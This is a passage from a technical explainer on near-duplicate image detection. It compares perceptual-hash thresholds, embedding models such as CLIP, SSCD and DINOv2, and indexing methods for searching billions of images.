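| Comparison | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash | Blockhash | Wavelet hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compressed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Thumbnail | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Watermark | 12.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Crop | 16.9 | 32.6 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Border | 26.6 | 39.5 | 7.6 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
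| Mirror | 49.0 | 49.8 | 28.2 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Unrelated photographs | 49.0 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Standard deviation, unrelated | 6.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 12.4 |

Any of the published thresholds works for enlarged and compressed images. pHash gave 94 per cent of the enlarged pictures and 84 per cent of the compressed ones the same hash as the original. Reducing pictures to thumbnails changed their pHash by 1.6 bits on average, which supports Jones and Oyen's 5-bit threshold for comparing uploads with thumbnails.

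The choice of threshold matters most for cropped copies. A 5 per cent crop changed the pHash by 11 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, a threshold of 5 catches about 6 per cent of these copies, a threshold of 10 about half, and a threshold of 22 nearly all. For bordered copies, whose hashes changed by 17 bits on average, a threshold of 10 catches only about one in ten and 22 catches about nine in ten. So 22 is a sensible threshold for recognizing edited copies of one picture in a small set, failing only when the set grows.

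PDQ's recommended threshold misses almost all of these crops, which change about a third of its bits. Dalins and colleagues found the same on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. Removing less than 5 per cent of an image moved its PDQ hash more than 30 bits from the original, and by about 20 per cent the distances were nearly random. Rotations beyond about 5 degrees had a similar effect. When they also compared the extra hashes for flipped and turned versions, the closest hash was about 57 bits away on average across all crop sizes, so a match would have needed a threshold near 60.

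In the same tests, PDQ handled changes of file format almost perfectly. About 95 per cent of the converted files kept exactly the same hash, another 5 per cent differed in 2 bits, and 99.96 per cent fell within the threshold. Watermarks were harder, and just over half the copies marked with the police logo differed by more than 30 bits. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, a watermark changed PDQ by only 26 bits on average, and most marked copies would have counted as matches. Their watermark was much smaller than the police logo, which was opaque and a quarter the length of the picture's shorter side. A claim that a hash is "robust to watermarks" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the watermark.

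The police tests used one hash and a fixed threshold. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared hashes at equal false-match rates, which is fairer because the same bit threshold is stricter for some hashes than for others. They altered 2,000 registered product photographs in 35 ways, including light compression, heavy crops, added text and simulated re-photographing. They counted a success only if the original was the closest match and passed a threshold that let through one unrelated pair in 10 million.

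| Hash | Original was the closest match | Original was closest and passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| pHash, 64 bits | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 58.9% | 49.2% |
| PDQ, 256 bits | 57.9% | 49.5% |

The two versions of pHash ranked the original first about equally often, but far more of the longer version's matches passed the threshold. In the coin-toss model, the distances between unrelated images have a standard deviation of 6.3 per cent of the bits for a 64-bit hash and 3.1 per cent for a 256-bit one. The narrower spread can't help when an edit makes the copy's hash look random. PDQ never ranked the original first when a centred crop kept 70 per cent of each side.

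*Comparative Evaluation of Perceptual Hashing and Deep Embedding Methods* reports worse results, with hashes nearly perfect on exact copies and poor on everything else. Part of the reason is that one of its two test sets contains four separate photographs of each object, mostly from different angles, which it counts as near-duplicates. If a copy has to come from the same source picture, a hash that fails to match these photographs is working as intended. The paper also recommends the same cut-off for average, difference, cosine and wavelet hashes, even though McKeown and Buchanan found almost twice as much spread among unrelated images for the wavelet hash as for pHash.

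Hamming distance also discards the positions of the differing bits. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, tested 20,000 Flickr photographs and found that many edits leave a pattern in those positions. Mirroring, for example, flips alternate columns of a pHash, so a mirrored copy looks unrelated by the number of differing bits but not by their positions. He tried three other ways of comparing hashes and found that a different comparison can eliminate the mirroring problem without any change to the stored hashes, which matters to organizations that hold hashes but not the images. A very large distance, such as that between a photograph and its negative, can also be informative. McKeown and Buchanan point out that a distance near 100 per cent is as unlikely by chance as one near 0.

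### Choosing a threshold from the two distributions

To choose a threshold, the investigator can take pictures like those in the corpus, apply the edits that the check should tolerate, and measure the distance between each picture and its altered copies. The investigator then measures the distances between pictures known to be unrelated. If the two sets of distances do not overlap, the threshold can go in the gap between them. If they do overlap, McKeown notes, any threshold is a trade-off between false matches and missed copies.

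*A-Tag* (2026), a proposal for tagging files, found a clear gap between altered copies and different images. Altered copies stayed close to their originals, while different images were at least 80 to 100 bits apart, except for some near-duplicates in the test images. A threshold of 30 bits matched 99.68 per cent of the genuine pairs and wrongly accepted about 8 of some 20 million pairs of different images. Only 95.2 per cent of copies reduced to half their original size matched.

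A set of "unrelated" images usually contains some related ones, as those near-duplicates show. If they stay in, the threshold has to be so strict that it excludes real copies. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' catalogue, sellers reused the same artwork on cases for different phones and the same photograph for several listings. Without any cleaning, PDQ's detection rate fell from 49.5 to 21.4 per cent, and the 256-bit pHash had no usable threshold.

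Cleaning can make a hash look more accurate than it is, though, because it can remove genuine false matches along with real copies. The main rule risked this by dropping any pair within 16 bits under PDQ, as well as pairs that two neural networks rated as very similar. Under a stricter rule, which removed a pair only if two of the three measures agreed, PDQ scored 47.1 per cent. The main result holds under both rules, but only a person looking at the closest pairs can tell which are real copies.

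The investigator also has to check pairs beyond the threshold, because checking only the flagged pairs measures precision but not how many copies were missed. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates in collections of three-dimensional medical scans, labelled 5,000 pairs by hand, 1,000 below its threshold of 100 bits and 4,000 above it. It used a long hash, with some distances above 300 bits. Of the pairs below the threshold, 99 per cent were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of those above it, and most of these missed duplicates were not far past the cut-off. Each pair matched a scan with its nearest candidate, and duplicates would be far rarer among random pairs.

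The threshold also depends on the size of the corpus. Suppose an investigator will accept one false match per 100 queries against 5.85 billion images. The chance that an unrelated pair counts as a match must then be no more than 1.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Under the coin-toss model, a 64-bit hash meets this limit with a threshold of 5 bits but not 6. McKeown and Buchanan's figures suggest that a 5-bit threshold would find nearly every recompressed or resized copy but miss most slightly cropped ones.

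The model's figure is a lower bound on the error, and the real error is difficult to measure at that scale. Kazempourradi and colleagues report a false-match rate only if it corresponds to at least five false pairs in their test images. To confirm a rate of 1.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> by the same rule, they would need about three trillion comparisons, a thousand times as many as they made. They set each threshold on half of the unregistered images and checked it on the other half. Thresholds meant to give false matches for 1 per cent of queries gave them for between 0.2 and 1.3 per cent on the second half, depending on the method.

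All of these rates are for ordinary edits, but someone can also deliberately alter an image to avoid or force a match.

The right threshold also depends on the number of queries. A person checking one picture against LAION-5B can use a threshold of 10 and review about a hundred candidates, perhaps more if the picture is plain. Someone checking 9,000 generated images, as Somepalli and colleagues did, would get more than half a million candidates even under the optimistic model, and would need a lower threshold, a longer hash or a second automatic test.

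## What does an embedding measure, and which model should supply it?

A neural network can learn from examples to ignore edits, such as a crop or a mirror flip, that substantially change a perceptual hash, which is computed with a fixed formula. The network's output, called an embedding, is usually a list of several hundred numbers.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

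$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Programs usually scale every embedding to length 1 first. The cosine is then the sum of products, and the squared straight-line distance between the vectors is 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so ranking by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

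The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning on their own, unlike the bits of a pHash. The meaning of a high cosine similarity depends on how the developers trained the network.

If a network spread unrelated pictures evenly in all directions, the cosine between two embeddings of 512 numbers would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. A score of 0.5 would practically never occur by chance. Real networks crowd many pictures into a few directions, so unrelated pictures can score much higher. The amount of crowding differs between networks, so a score of 0.9 can indicate quite different degrees of likeness in different models.

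### How the training pairs define "near"

CLIP and SSCD both learn by contrastive training. Developers give the network pairs of items that belong together, and training adjusts the network until partners lie closer to each other than to anything else. A simple version for images is SimCLR, the method from which Pizzi and colleagues developed SSCD. SimCLR takes a batch of *N* pictures and makes two randomly edited versions of each. For version *i* and its partner *j*, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

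$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity and *τ*, called the temperature, is a small constant. The fraction is the partner's share of the total over all the other versions in the batch. When the partner scores well above everything else, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

Suppose the partner scores 0.8 and the closest unrelated picture 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the partner's term is about 7 times as large as the other picture's, and at 0.05 it is about 55 times as large. Pizzi and colleagues used 0.05 and batches of 4,096 pictures, so each edited version was contrasted with 8,190 versions of other pictures.

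The developers' choice of partners decides what "near" means. CLIP pairs each picture with its caption. Its training brings a photograph of a dog towards the words "a dog on a beach" and away from the captions of other pictures, but never compares two photographs directly. Two photographs end up close together if similar captions suit them. If captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, training does little to make the network record it. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) likewise describes CLIP's training as favouring categories over fine visual detail.

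*Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) argues that the cosine between two CLIP image embeddings may be a poor measure of visual likeness. Its method for detecting AI-generated images compares the embeddings of an image and an altered version of it. This worked less well with CLIP than with DINOv2, a network trained without captions. CLIP came close to DINOv2 when the method instead compared how each version related to the caption's embedding.

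DINO, the first model in that family, learns from pictures alone. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture, and the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. Unlike SimCLR, DINO doesn't explicitly push different pictures apart. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors.

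### How SSCD learns to recognize copies

SSCD's partners are two versions of one picture, as in SimCLR, but the edits are closer to what people do to pictures online. Pizzi and colleagues added them in stages:

| Stage | Edits |
|---|---|
| SimCLR's own | Mirror flips, random crops, colour changes, greyscale, mild blur |
| Strong blur | Heavy blur on half of the images |
| Advanced | Rotation (10%), added text (10%), emoji (20%), JPEG compression (20%) |
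| Mixed images | Two pictures blended (2.5%), or a rectangle of one pasted into another (2.5%) |

Strong blur removes fine detail, so the network has to rely on the broad layout, much as pHash does by keeping only low frequencies. SSCD also learns to ignore mirror flips, which invert half the bits of a pHash. The mixed images imitate collages. Each has two sources, so Pizzi and colleagues changed the loss to treat it as a match for both.

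Training a network to ignore an edit also makes it less sensitive to real differences of that kind. SSCD is trained to match a picture even when text has been added to it, so it is imprecise with images that consist entirely of text.

The network is a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design that produces a grid of responses to different parts of the picture. SimCLR averages the grid, while SSCD cubes the values, averages them and takes the cube root, which gives strong local responses more weight. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 3 and the cubic average is 5.7. A final step converts the result into 512 numbers.

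The change that helped most was an extra term in the loss that spreads the embeddings apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\Big)$$

For each embedding *z*<sub>i</sub>, the formula takes the distance to the nearest embedding of a different source picture. The logarithm gives the term its strongest effect at short distances. Moving a neighbour from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that picture's contribution by 0.69, while moving it from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the contribution by only 0.09. Pizzi and colleagues call this entropy regularization, because entropy measures how evenly something is spread.

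An even spread lets one threshold work for every query. Suppose a network places sunsets so close together that two unrelated ones typically score 0.8, while an unusual sculpture scores 0.3 against its nearest unrelated image. A threshold of 0.7 would flag nearly every sunset, and a threshold of 0.9 would miss an edited copy of the sculpture that scored 0.75. When Pizzi and colleagues added the term to SimCLR, the distances from images to their nearest non-matches grew, varied less, and were better separated from the distances between true copies.

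The term makes the network worse at recognizing categories, since a classifier works best when all pictures of dogs lie close together. Pizzi and colleagues gave it 30 times the weight of the contrastive loss. Above 40 times, training became unstable, and the embeddings spread evenly but stopped keeping copies together.

### Score normalization

An investigator can also correct for crowding after training. Score normalization compares the query with a background set, a collection of pictures that should contain no copies of it, and subtracts the typical score of its closest neighbours there. With the settings that Pizzi and colleagues chose, the adjusted score of a query *q* against a corpus image *r* is

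$$\hat{s}(q,r)=s(q,r)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}s(q,b_i)$$

where *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> are the query's three nearest neighbours in the background set. Suppose a plain blue sky scores 0.70 against a corpus image and averages 0.65 against its background neighbours. Its adjusted score is 0.05. A distinctive painting that scores 0.60 against a corpus image and 0.20 against the background gets 0.40, so it now ranks above the sky.

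To apply the correction in an ordinary search, the program appends the negative of the query's average background score to the query embedding and 1 to each corpus embedding. The sum of products is then the adjusted score. But normalization can hide copies that resemble the background set. If the background contains the same picture as the corpus, the subtraction cancels the match. Web collections contain many repeats, so an investigator who takes the background from one has to check whether it shares pictures with the corpus.

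### Results on edited copies

Douze and colleagues built the DISC2021 benchmark for a competition on image copy detection. Its validation set has 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries. The queries include 10,000 copies of reference images, edited automatically or by hand, and the rest have no match.

The benchmark's main score is micro average precision. Kim, Woo and Nang (2024) explain in *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* that it merges the candidate pairs from all queries into one list, sorted by similarity. Going down the list, it records the precision each time a true copy appears, and averages these values over all true copies. If there are two true copies and the list runs correct, wrong, correct, the precision is 1 at the first copy and 2/3 at the second, so the score is 83 out of 100. If the wrong pair came from a query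 with no copy, an average computed separately for each query with a copy would still be 100. The merged list gives a lower score because no single similarity threshold could accept both true copies without also accepting the wrong pair.

Pizzi and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Training images | Score | Score after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 32.2 | 53.8 |
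| SSCD, blur only | ImageNet | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| SSCD, all edits | ImageNet | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| SSCD, all edits | DISC2021 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SSCD, larger network | DISC2021 | 63.7 | 75.3 |

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, though neither SimCLR nor SSCD uses the labels. The DISC2021 training images are a separate set of one million with no known copies. Normalization adds 21 points to SimCLR but 11 to SSCD, as expected if SSCD's embeddings are already more evenly spread.

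Pizzi and colleagues also tested changes one at a time. Lowering the temperature raised the score from 14.1 to 26.0, and adding the spreading term raised it from 33.0 to 50.4. The spreading term also increased how often the right image ranked first, from 58.6 to 69.8 per cent of cases, so it does more than make similarity scores comparable between queries.

When both were trained on ImageNet, SSCD returned the original first for 78 per cent of the copied queries and SimCLR for 39 per cent. SimCLR often matched a blurry query to another blurry picture, or a query with slanted text to a picture with slanted lines. SimCLR found an original that SSCD missed in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

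The scores fall when the test includes more look-alikes. On NDEC, a version of the benchmark in which about half of the queries resemble a reference image without being copies, Kim and colleagues report 42.4 for SSCD and 18.1 for DINO. They also trained a small network to reproduce SSCD's similarity scores. With 64 numbers per image, it scored 53.5 on DISC2021 after normalization, almost the same as DINO scored with 1,500 numbers per image.

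Later models improve on SSCD mainly at high precision. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) records where each pixel moves during an edit and trains a network, CopyNCE, to match the small patches of the two versions that contain the same pixels. CopyNCE scores 70.5 without normalization and 72.6 with it, which is practically equal to SSCD's normalized score of 72.5. At 90 per cent precision, CopyNCE finds 63.6 per cent of the copies without normalization and 68.4 per cent with it, compared with 38.3 and 63.1 per cent for SSCD.

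Lu and colleagues also trained a version that takes both images as input and judges the pair. It scored up to 88.7, but it produces no embedding that an investigator could store and search, so it is only practical for checking a shortlist.

### Ten models on ten datasets

DISC2021 tests models on edited photographs. Somepalli and colleagues compared ten models on ten datasets to choose a tool for checking generated images. Five of the datasets test ordinary retrieval, where the right answer is another picture of the same building, object or kind of bird. The researchers made the other five because existing datasets did not fit their definition of replicated content.

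They pasted square patches from one photograph into another. They also cut objects or backgrounds out of photographs, altered them and placed them in new pictures. For the last two datasets, they kept either half of a picture, cut along a diagonal, or a square covering a fifth of it, and had an image generator fill in the rest, which is called outpainting. The result resembles a generated image that reproduces part of a training picture.

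The table gives scores for four of the models on seven of the datasets. Each score is the mean of the average precision over all queries, so it measures ranking and does not require a common threshold.

| Dataset | CLIP | Swin | DINO | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford landmarks | 39.9 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Paris landmarks | 68.9 | 72.1 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Toys and products (INSTRE) | 73.2 | 68.5 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
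| Objects placed in new pictures (COCO) | 20.4 | 24.5 | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| Pasted squares | 59.5 | 74.8 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Outpainted from a diagonal half | 47.5 | 40.7 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| Outpainted from a square patch | 8.76 | 14.75 | 95.86 | 96.11 |

Swin is a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Somepalli and colleagues compared DINO embeddings piece by piece and kept the best match, which helps find copied regions.

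CLIP beats SSCD on all five retrieval datasets, including the three in the table, but does far worse on every dataset with copied content. Its score of 8.76 on the outpainted patches fits its training, which matches images to captions. A fifth of each outpainted picture comes from the original and the generator fills in the rest, so captions for the two pictures may have little in common. SSCD's low retrieval scores are not a weakness for a copy check, since two visitors' photographs of the same Oxford college are not copies.

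Averaging over all ten datasets hides this difference. DINO and Swin each have an average rank of 4.1, and SSCD has 4.2, even though Swin scores only 14.75 on the outpainted patches. SSCD had the best overall results on the five datasets with copied content. The outpainted images came from ImageNet, which SSCD was trained on, but Swin was too, so this can't explain SSCD's advantage.

To test the effect of the training pairs, Somepalli and colleagues made one of the ten models by training MoCo, another contrastive model, further on pictures with pasted patches. The extra training raised its score on the outpainted patches from 20.6 to 47.0 but lowered its score on Oxford landmarks from 30.3 to 25.0. Oddly, its score on the pasted squares also fell, from 66.0 to 55.7, so training on an edit does not guarantee better results on that edit.

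### What CLIP embeddings miss

Several checks on image generators use CLIP embeddings, including the search for repeated pictures that led to the Lotz portrait. The ready-made search indexes for LAION-5B use them too. CLIP is a reasonable first filter for finding whole pictures that occur many times, because small edits barely change its embeddings. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on 2,000 pictures, each in eight versions that differed in compression, brightness, contrast, colour and cropping. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same picture was 0.974.

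Visibly different images can also have very similar CLIP embeddings. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), researchers searched ImageNet and part of LAION for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and chose 150 for which they could write simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. The differences that CLIP missed fell into nine groups, including orientation, the number of objects, viewpoint and written text.

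These scores overlap with those of real copies. The eight versions of one picture in the 2026 test averaged only 0.893, so some of its edited copies must score below 0.95, while the CLIP-blind pairs score above it. The two experiments used slightly different versions of CLIP, but a threshold near 0.95 is unlikely to separate the groups completely. The search for CLIP-blind pairs deliberately selected failures, so it does not measure how common they are.

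Larger CLIP models still have this problem. The researchers tested whether models could match the two pictures in a pair to the right captions, with 15 pairs for each kind of difference. OpenAI's standard CLIP model matched 19.3 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the best of the larger models matched 39.3 per cent. The larger models improved clearly on only two of the nine kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object.

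Later attempts to fix the problem have had modest effects. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that training CLIP to agree more closely with DINOv2 added 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points on this test. *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports an improvement from training the image network further, and notes that the test's designers chose the pairs specifically to make the original CLIP fail.

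A high CLIP score is therefore a reason to inspect a pair of images, but a low score doesn't rule out copying. If an image reuses only one object, such as the sofa, the source may not appear among the top few results that a person inspects.

### Newer general-purpose encoders

DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a newer model trained with captions, are all better than the original CLIP at telling similar objects apart. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) compared the models on 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarves in Wrocław, Poland, many from series in the same style. For each photograph, Kargın used the models to find the most similar one among the rest.

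| Model | Right statue first | Right statue first, photographer's other pictures removed | Unknown statues accepted, by best score | Unknown statues accepted, by lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 85.2% | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 75.0% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 54.1% | 67.4% | 59.1% |

For the last two columns, Kargın removed every photograph of the query's statue, so the right answer was to reject all candidates. Each threshold accepted 90 per cent of the queries whose statue was still in the collection. When only the best score was compared with the threshold, CLIP wrongly accepted two-thirds of the unknown statues.

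SigLIP 2's result suggests that training with captions does not fully explain CLIP's poor result. SigLIP 2 also learns from images without captions, which may account for part of its lead. Image patch size matters too. A CLIP model with smaller patches than the one in the table reached 87.7 per cent.

Using the best match's lead over the runner-up is similar to score normalization, because it measures how far the best match stands out from other close candidates. It cut false acceptances by about half for DINOv2 and almost two-thirds for DINOv3. Kargın first grouped the photographs by statue, so the runner-up was always a different object. In a web corpus with repeated pictures, the runner-up to a true match is often another copy of the same picture, and the lead would be close to zero. An investigator would have to group the copies first.

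A model scores higher on the dwarf test if it matches separate photographs of one statue. A copy check that counts only images from the same source picture should keep those photographs apart, so DINOv3's lead does not show that it detects copies better than SSCD.

The ranking of general-purpose models also depends on the subject. *IsoCLIP* (2026), which adapts CLIP-style models for comparing images with images, reports that DINOv2 scored higher than the adapted model at retrieving birds (67.0 to 53.0) but lower on cars (22.3 to 62.3). The choice of embedding model can also change the result of an evaluation. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which compared programs that add synthetic environmental conditions to pictures, OpenAI's program came out best when measured with CLIP and Qwen's when measured with DINOv3.

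*MONET*, a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, provides three embeddings for every image. It recommends DINOv2 for finding similar scenes, CLIP for searching with words, and SSCD for removing duplicates.

### Thresholds for SSCD

Researchers who use SSCD set its threshold at different levels:

| Threshold | Source | What it should separate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
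| Cosine above 0.5 | Somepalli and colleagues | Generated images that deserve inspection from the rest | Visual inspection of about 170 pairs above it, with much copying |
| Cosine of at least 0.75 | *MONET* | Near-duplicates to delete from different images to keep | 90% precision on DISC2021, and inspection of pairs at many score levels |
| Distance below 0.7 | Notes with the SSCD code | Copies from other images | The cosine threshold of 0.75 expressed as a distance |
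| Cosine above 0.95 | Somepalli and colleagues | Repeated training images from merely similar ones | Set by definition |

*sscd copy detection*, the notes that accompany the code, gives the 0.7 threshold as a straight-line distance, where smaller means more alike. The squared distance between unit-length embeddings is 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of 0.71. Using 0.7 as a cosine threshold would therefore be looser than the notes recommend.

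The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 differ partly because a false match has different consequences. Somepalli and colleagues inspected every pair above 0.5, so a false match took them only a few seconds to reject. They were also looking for images that reuse only a background or an object, which tend to score lower than whole copies. *MONET* deleted images automatically, so a false match could remove a distinct image. Among random pairs inspected in bands 0.05 wide, those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, apart from some charts and quotations on a shared template. Pairs just below 0.75 were related but distinct, such as different frames from one series. Most images in the collection scored below about 0.5 with their nearest neighbour.

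The two groups also used different versions of SSCD. Somepalli and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet, and *MONET* used one trained on the DISC2021 images, so the same score may not indicate the same degree of likeness. Reusing a threshold with an unrelated model is even less safe. Chen and colleagues combined features from CLIP and two other networks into one embedding and chose a threshold of 0.938 because it gave the highest accuracy on their own test pairs. Because that threshold was chosen for a different embedding, it doesn't apply to SSCD scores.

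Even at the threshold with the best evidence, precision depends on how common copies are. On DISC2021, one query in five is a copy. At 90 per cent precision, SSCD finds 38.3 per cent of the 10,000 copies, which is 3,830 correct matches and about 430 false ones, or nearly one false match per hundred queries. Suppose an investigator used the same threshold to compare a million generated pictures, 100 of them copies, with a million training images. If the pictures behaved like the benchmark's queries, the check would return about 38 copies and 8,500 false matches, a precision of less than half a per cent.

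## How can an image be compared with billions of others?

A laptop can compare one embedding with a million others in under a second, but the embeddings for all of LAION-5B do not fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Schuhmann and colleagues published a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers for every image. At two bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 9 terabytes.

| Representation | Bytes per image | 5.85 billion images |
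|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding, 768 numbers | 1,536 | 9.0 terabytes |
| SSCD embedding, 512 numbers | 1,024 | 6.0 terabytes |
| Compressed code in LAION's index | 128 | 749 gigabytes |
| PDQ hash | 32 | 187 gigabytes |
| Short compressed code | 16 | 94 gigabytes |
| pHash | 8 | 47 gigabytes |

Reading 9 terabytes from a solid-state drive at 5 gigabytes a second takes half an hour. An investigator with several thousand queries can compare them all during one pass, so an exhaustive search is practical for a single study.

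Deduplication takes much more computation because every image is a query. Comparing the 17 billion billion pairs in LAION-5B would need about 10<sup>22</sup> multiplications, and a processor doing 10 trillion a second would take more than 40 years. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* therefore compares all pairs in only 8 million LAION images, which would take the same processor less than an hour. It uses a consecutive slice of the records because LAION lists similar web domains together, so the slice was likely to contain large groups of copies.

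### Searching a few groups

Approximate nearest-neighbour search skips most of the comparisons but sometimes misses a neighbour. One common method, the inverted file, sorts the vectors into groups before the search. An algorithm called k-means forms the groups. It places a set of centre points, called centroids, among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the centroids settle.

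The program compares the query with the centroids and then searches only the closest group or groups. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) used 65,536 groups for the 2.32 billion images with English captions, an average of about 35,000 images per group. Searching four groups therefore takes about 207,000 comparisons, including those with the centroids, instead of 2.32 billion.

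The method can miss a copy that lies just across a border between groups. Suppose two centroids lie at 0 and 10 on a line, with a picture at 4.9 and its edited copy at 5.1. The two are close but belong to different groups, so a program that searches only the first picture's group misses the copy. Searching both groups finds it but takes twice as much computation.

Engineers measure such losses by comparing the index's results with those of an exhaustive search. If the index returns eight of a query's ten true nearest neighbours, its recall for that query is 0.8. Recall measures only how well the index reproduces the embedding's ranking. If the embedding places an edited copy far from the original, a search for one can miss the other even when recall is perfect.

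Grouping also reduces the computation needed for deduplication if the program compares images only within their own group. *SemDeDup*, a method from 2023, works this way. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) applied it to a LAION subset of about 440 million images in 50,000 groups. If the groups were equal in size, this would cut the number of pairs to compare by a factor of 50,000. The researchers set the similarity threshold to keep 63 per cent of the images, a share that had worked well for training, so the 37 per cent they removed is not an estimate of how many images were duplicates.

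### Compressing the vectors

Grouping reduces the number of comparisons, but the vectors still take up 9 terabytes. Product quantization shrinks them by cutting each vector into pieces. It then replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a short list of typical pieces. With 256 entries in the codebook, that number fits in one byte, so a 768-number embedding cut into 16 pieces shrinks from 1,536 bytes to 16.

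Here is a small example with vectors of four numbers, cut into two pieces, and codebooks of four entries:

| Entry | Codebook for the first piece | Codebook for the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | (1, 5) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (6, 2) |

Suppose image A has the embedding (5, 2, 1, 2). Its first piece, (5, 2), is closest to entry 2, and its second, (1, 2), is closest to entry 0. The index stores the code 2-0, which stands for (5, 1, 0, 2).

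A query has the embedding (4, 2, 1, 3). The program keeps the query uncompressed and computes the squared distance from each of its pieces to every codebook entry. The results are 10, 18, 2 and 10 for the first piece, and 2, 10, 10 and 26 for the second. For image A, the program adds entry 2 in the first list to entry 0 in the second, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. The estimated distance is the square root of 4, or 2, while the true distance is 1.41.

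With 16 pieces, the program fills in 4,096 table entries and then needs only 16 look-ups for each stored image, instead of 768 multiplications.

Most large indexes combine grouping with compression. They assign each vector to a group and then compress only its difference from the group's centroid. This difference is usually smaller than the vector itself, so it loses less in compression.

### Following links through a graph

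Another family of methods links every vector to a few dozen of its neighbours in advance. The search starts at an entry point, measures the query's distance to the linked vectors, and moves to the closest. It keeps a shortlist of the best vectors found so far and stops when following their links no longer improves the shortlist. A longer shortlist gives better recall but takes more time. The best-known version, HNSW, adds sparse upper layers whose links span longer distances, so the search reaches the right region quickly.

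HNSW needs a lot of memory. Jo Kristian Bergum, writing for the search company Vespa, notes that it has to hold the vectors in memory to answer quickly. The links would take another 936 gigabytes for 5.85 billion images, at 32 links per image and five bytes per link.

DiskANN, an influential design from 2019, moves the graph and the full vectors to a solid-state drive and keeps only compressed codes in memory, so its speed depends largely on the number of disk reads. *LAANN* (2026) compares several such systems on 100 million vectors at a recall of 0.9 for the ten nearest neighbours. On DEEP, a set of image embeddings, DiskANN needed 55 reads per query and answered 2,833 queries a second, while Starling, a later system, needed 39 reads and answered 3,741. On SIFT, a set of older, hand-designed image descriptors, DiskANN needed 154 reads per query and Starling needed 74.

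Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has gone into reducing these reads or the time spent waiting for them. PipeANN, from 2025, starts new reads before earlier ones finish. PageANN, also from 2025, packs neighbouring vectors into nodes the size of one disk page, so one read fetches several. In tests on a billion vectors, LAANN's lead over DiskANN, PipeANN and PageANN widened, because the efficiency of each read matters more when search paths are longer. Starling could not run at that size because it needed more memory than the test machine had.

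These results don't carry over directly to a copy check, because CLIP vectors have 768 numbers, while SIFT vectors have 128 and DEEP vectors 96. CLIP vectors therefore take more storage and more work per comparison.

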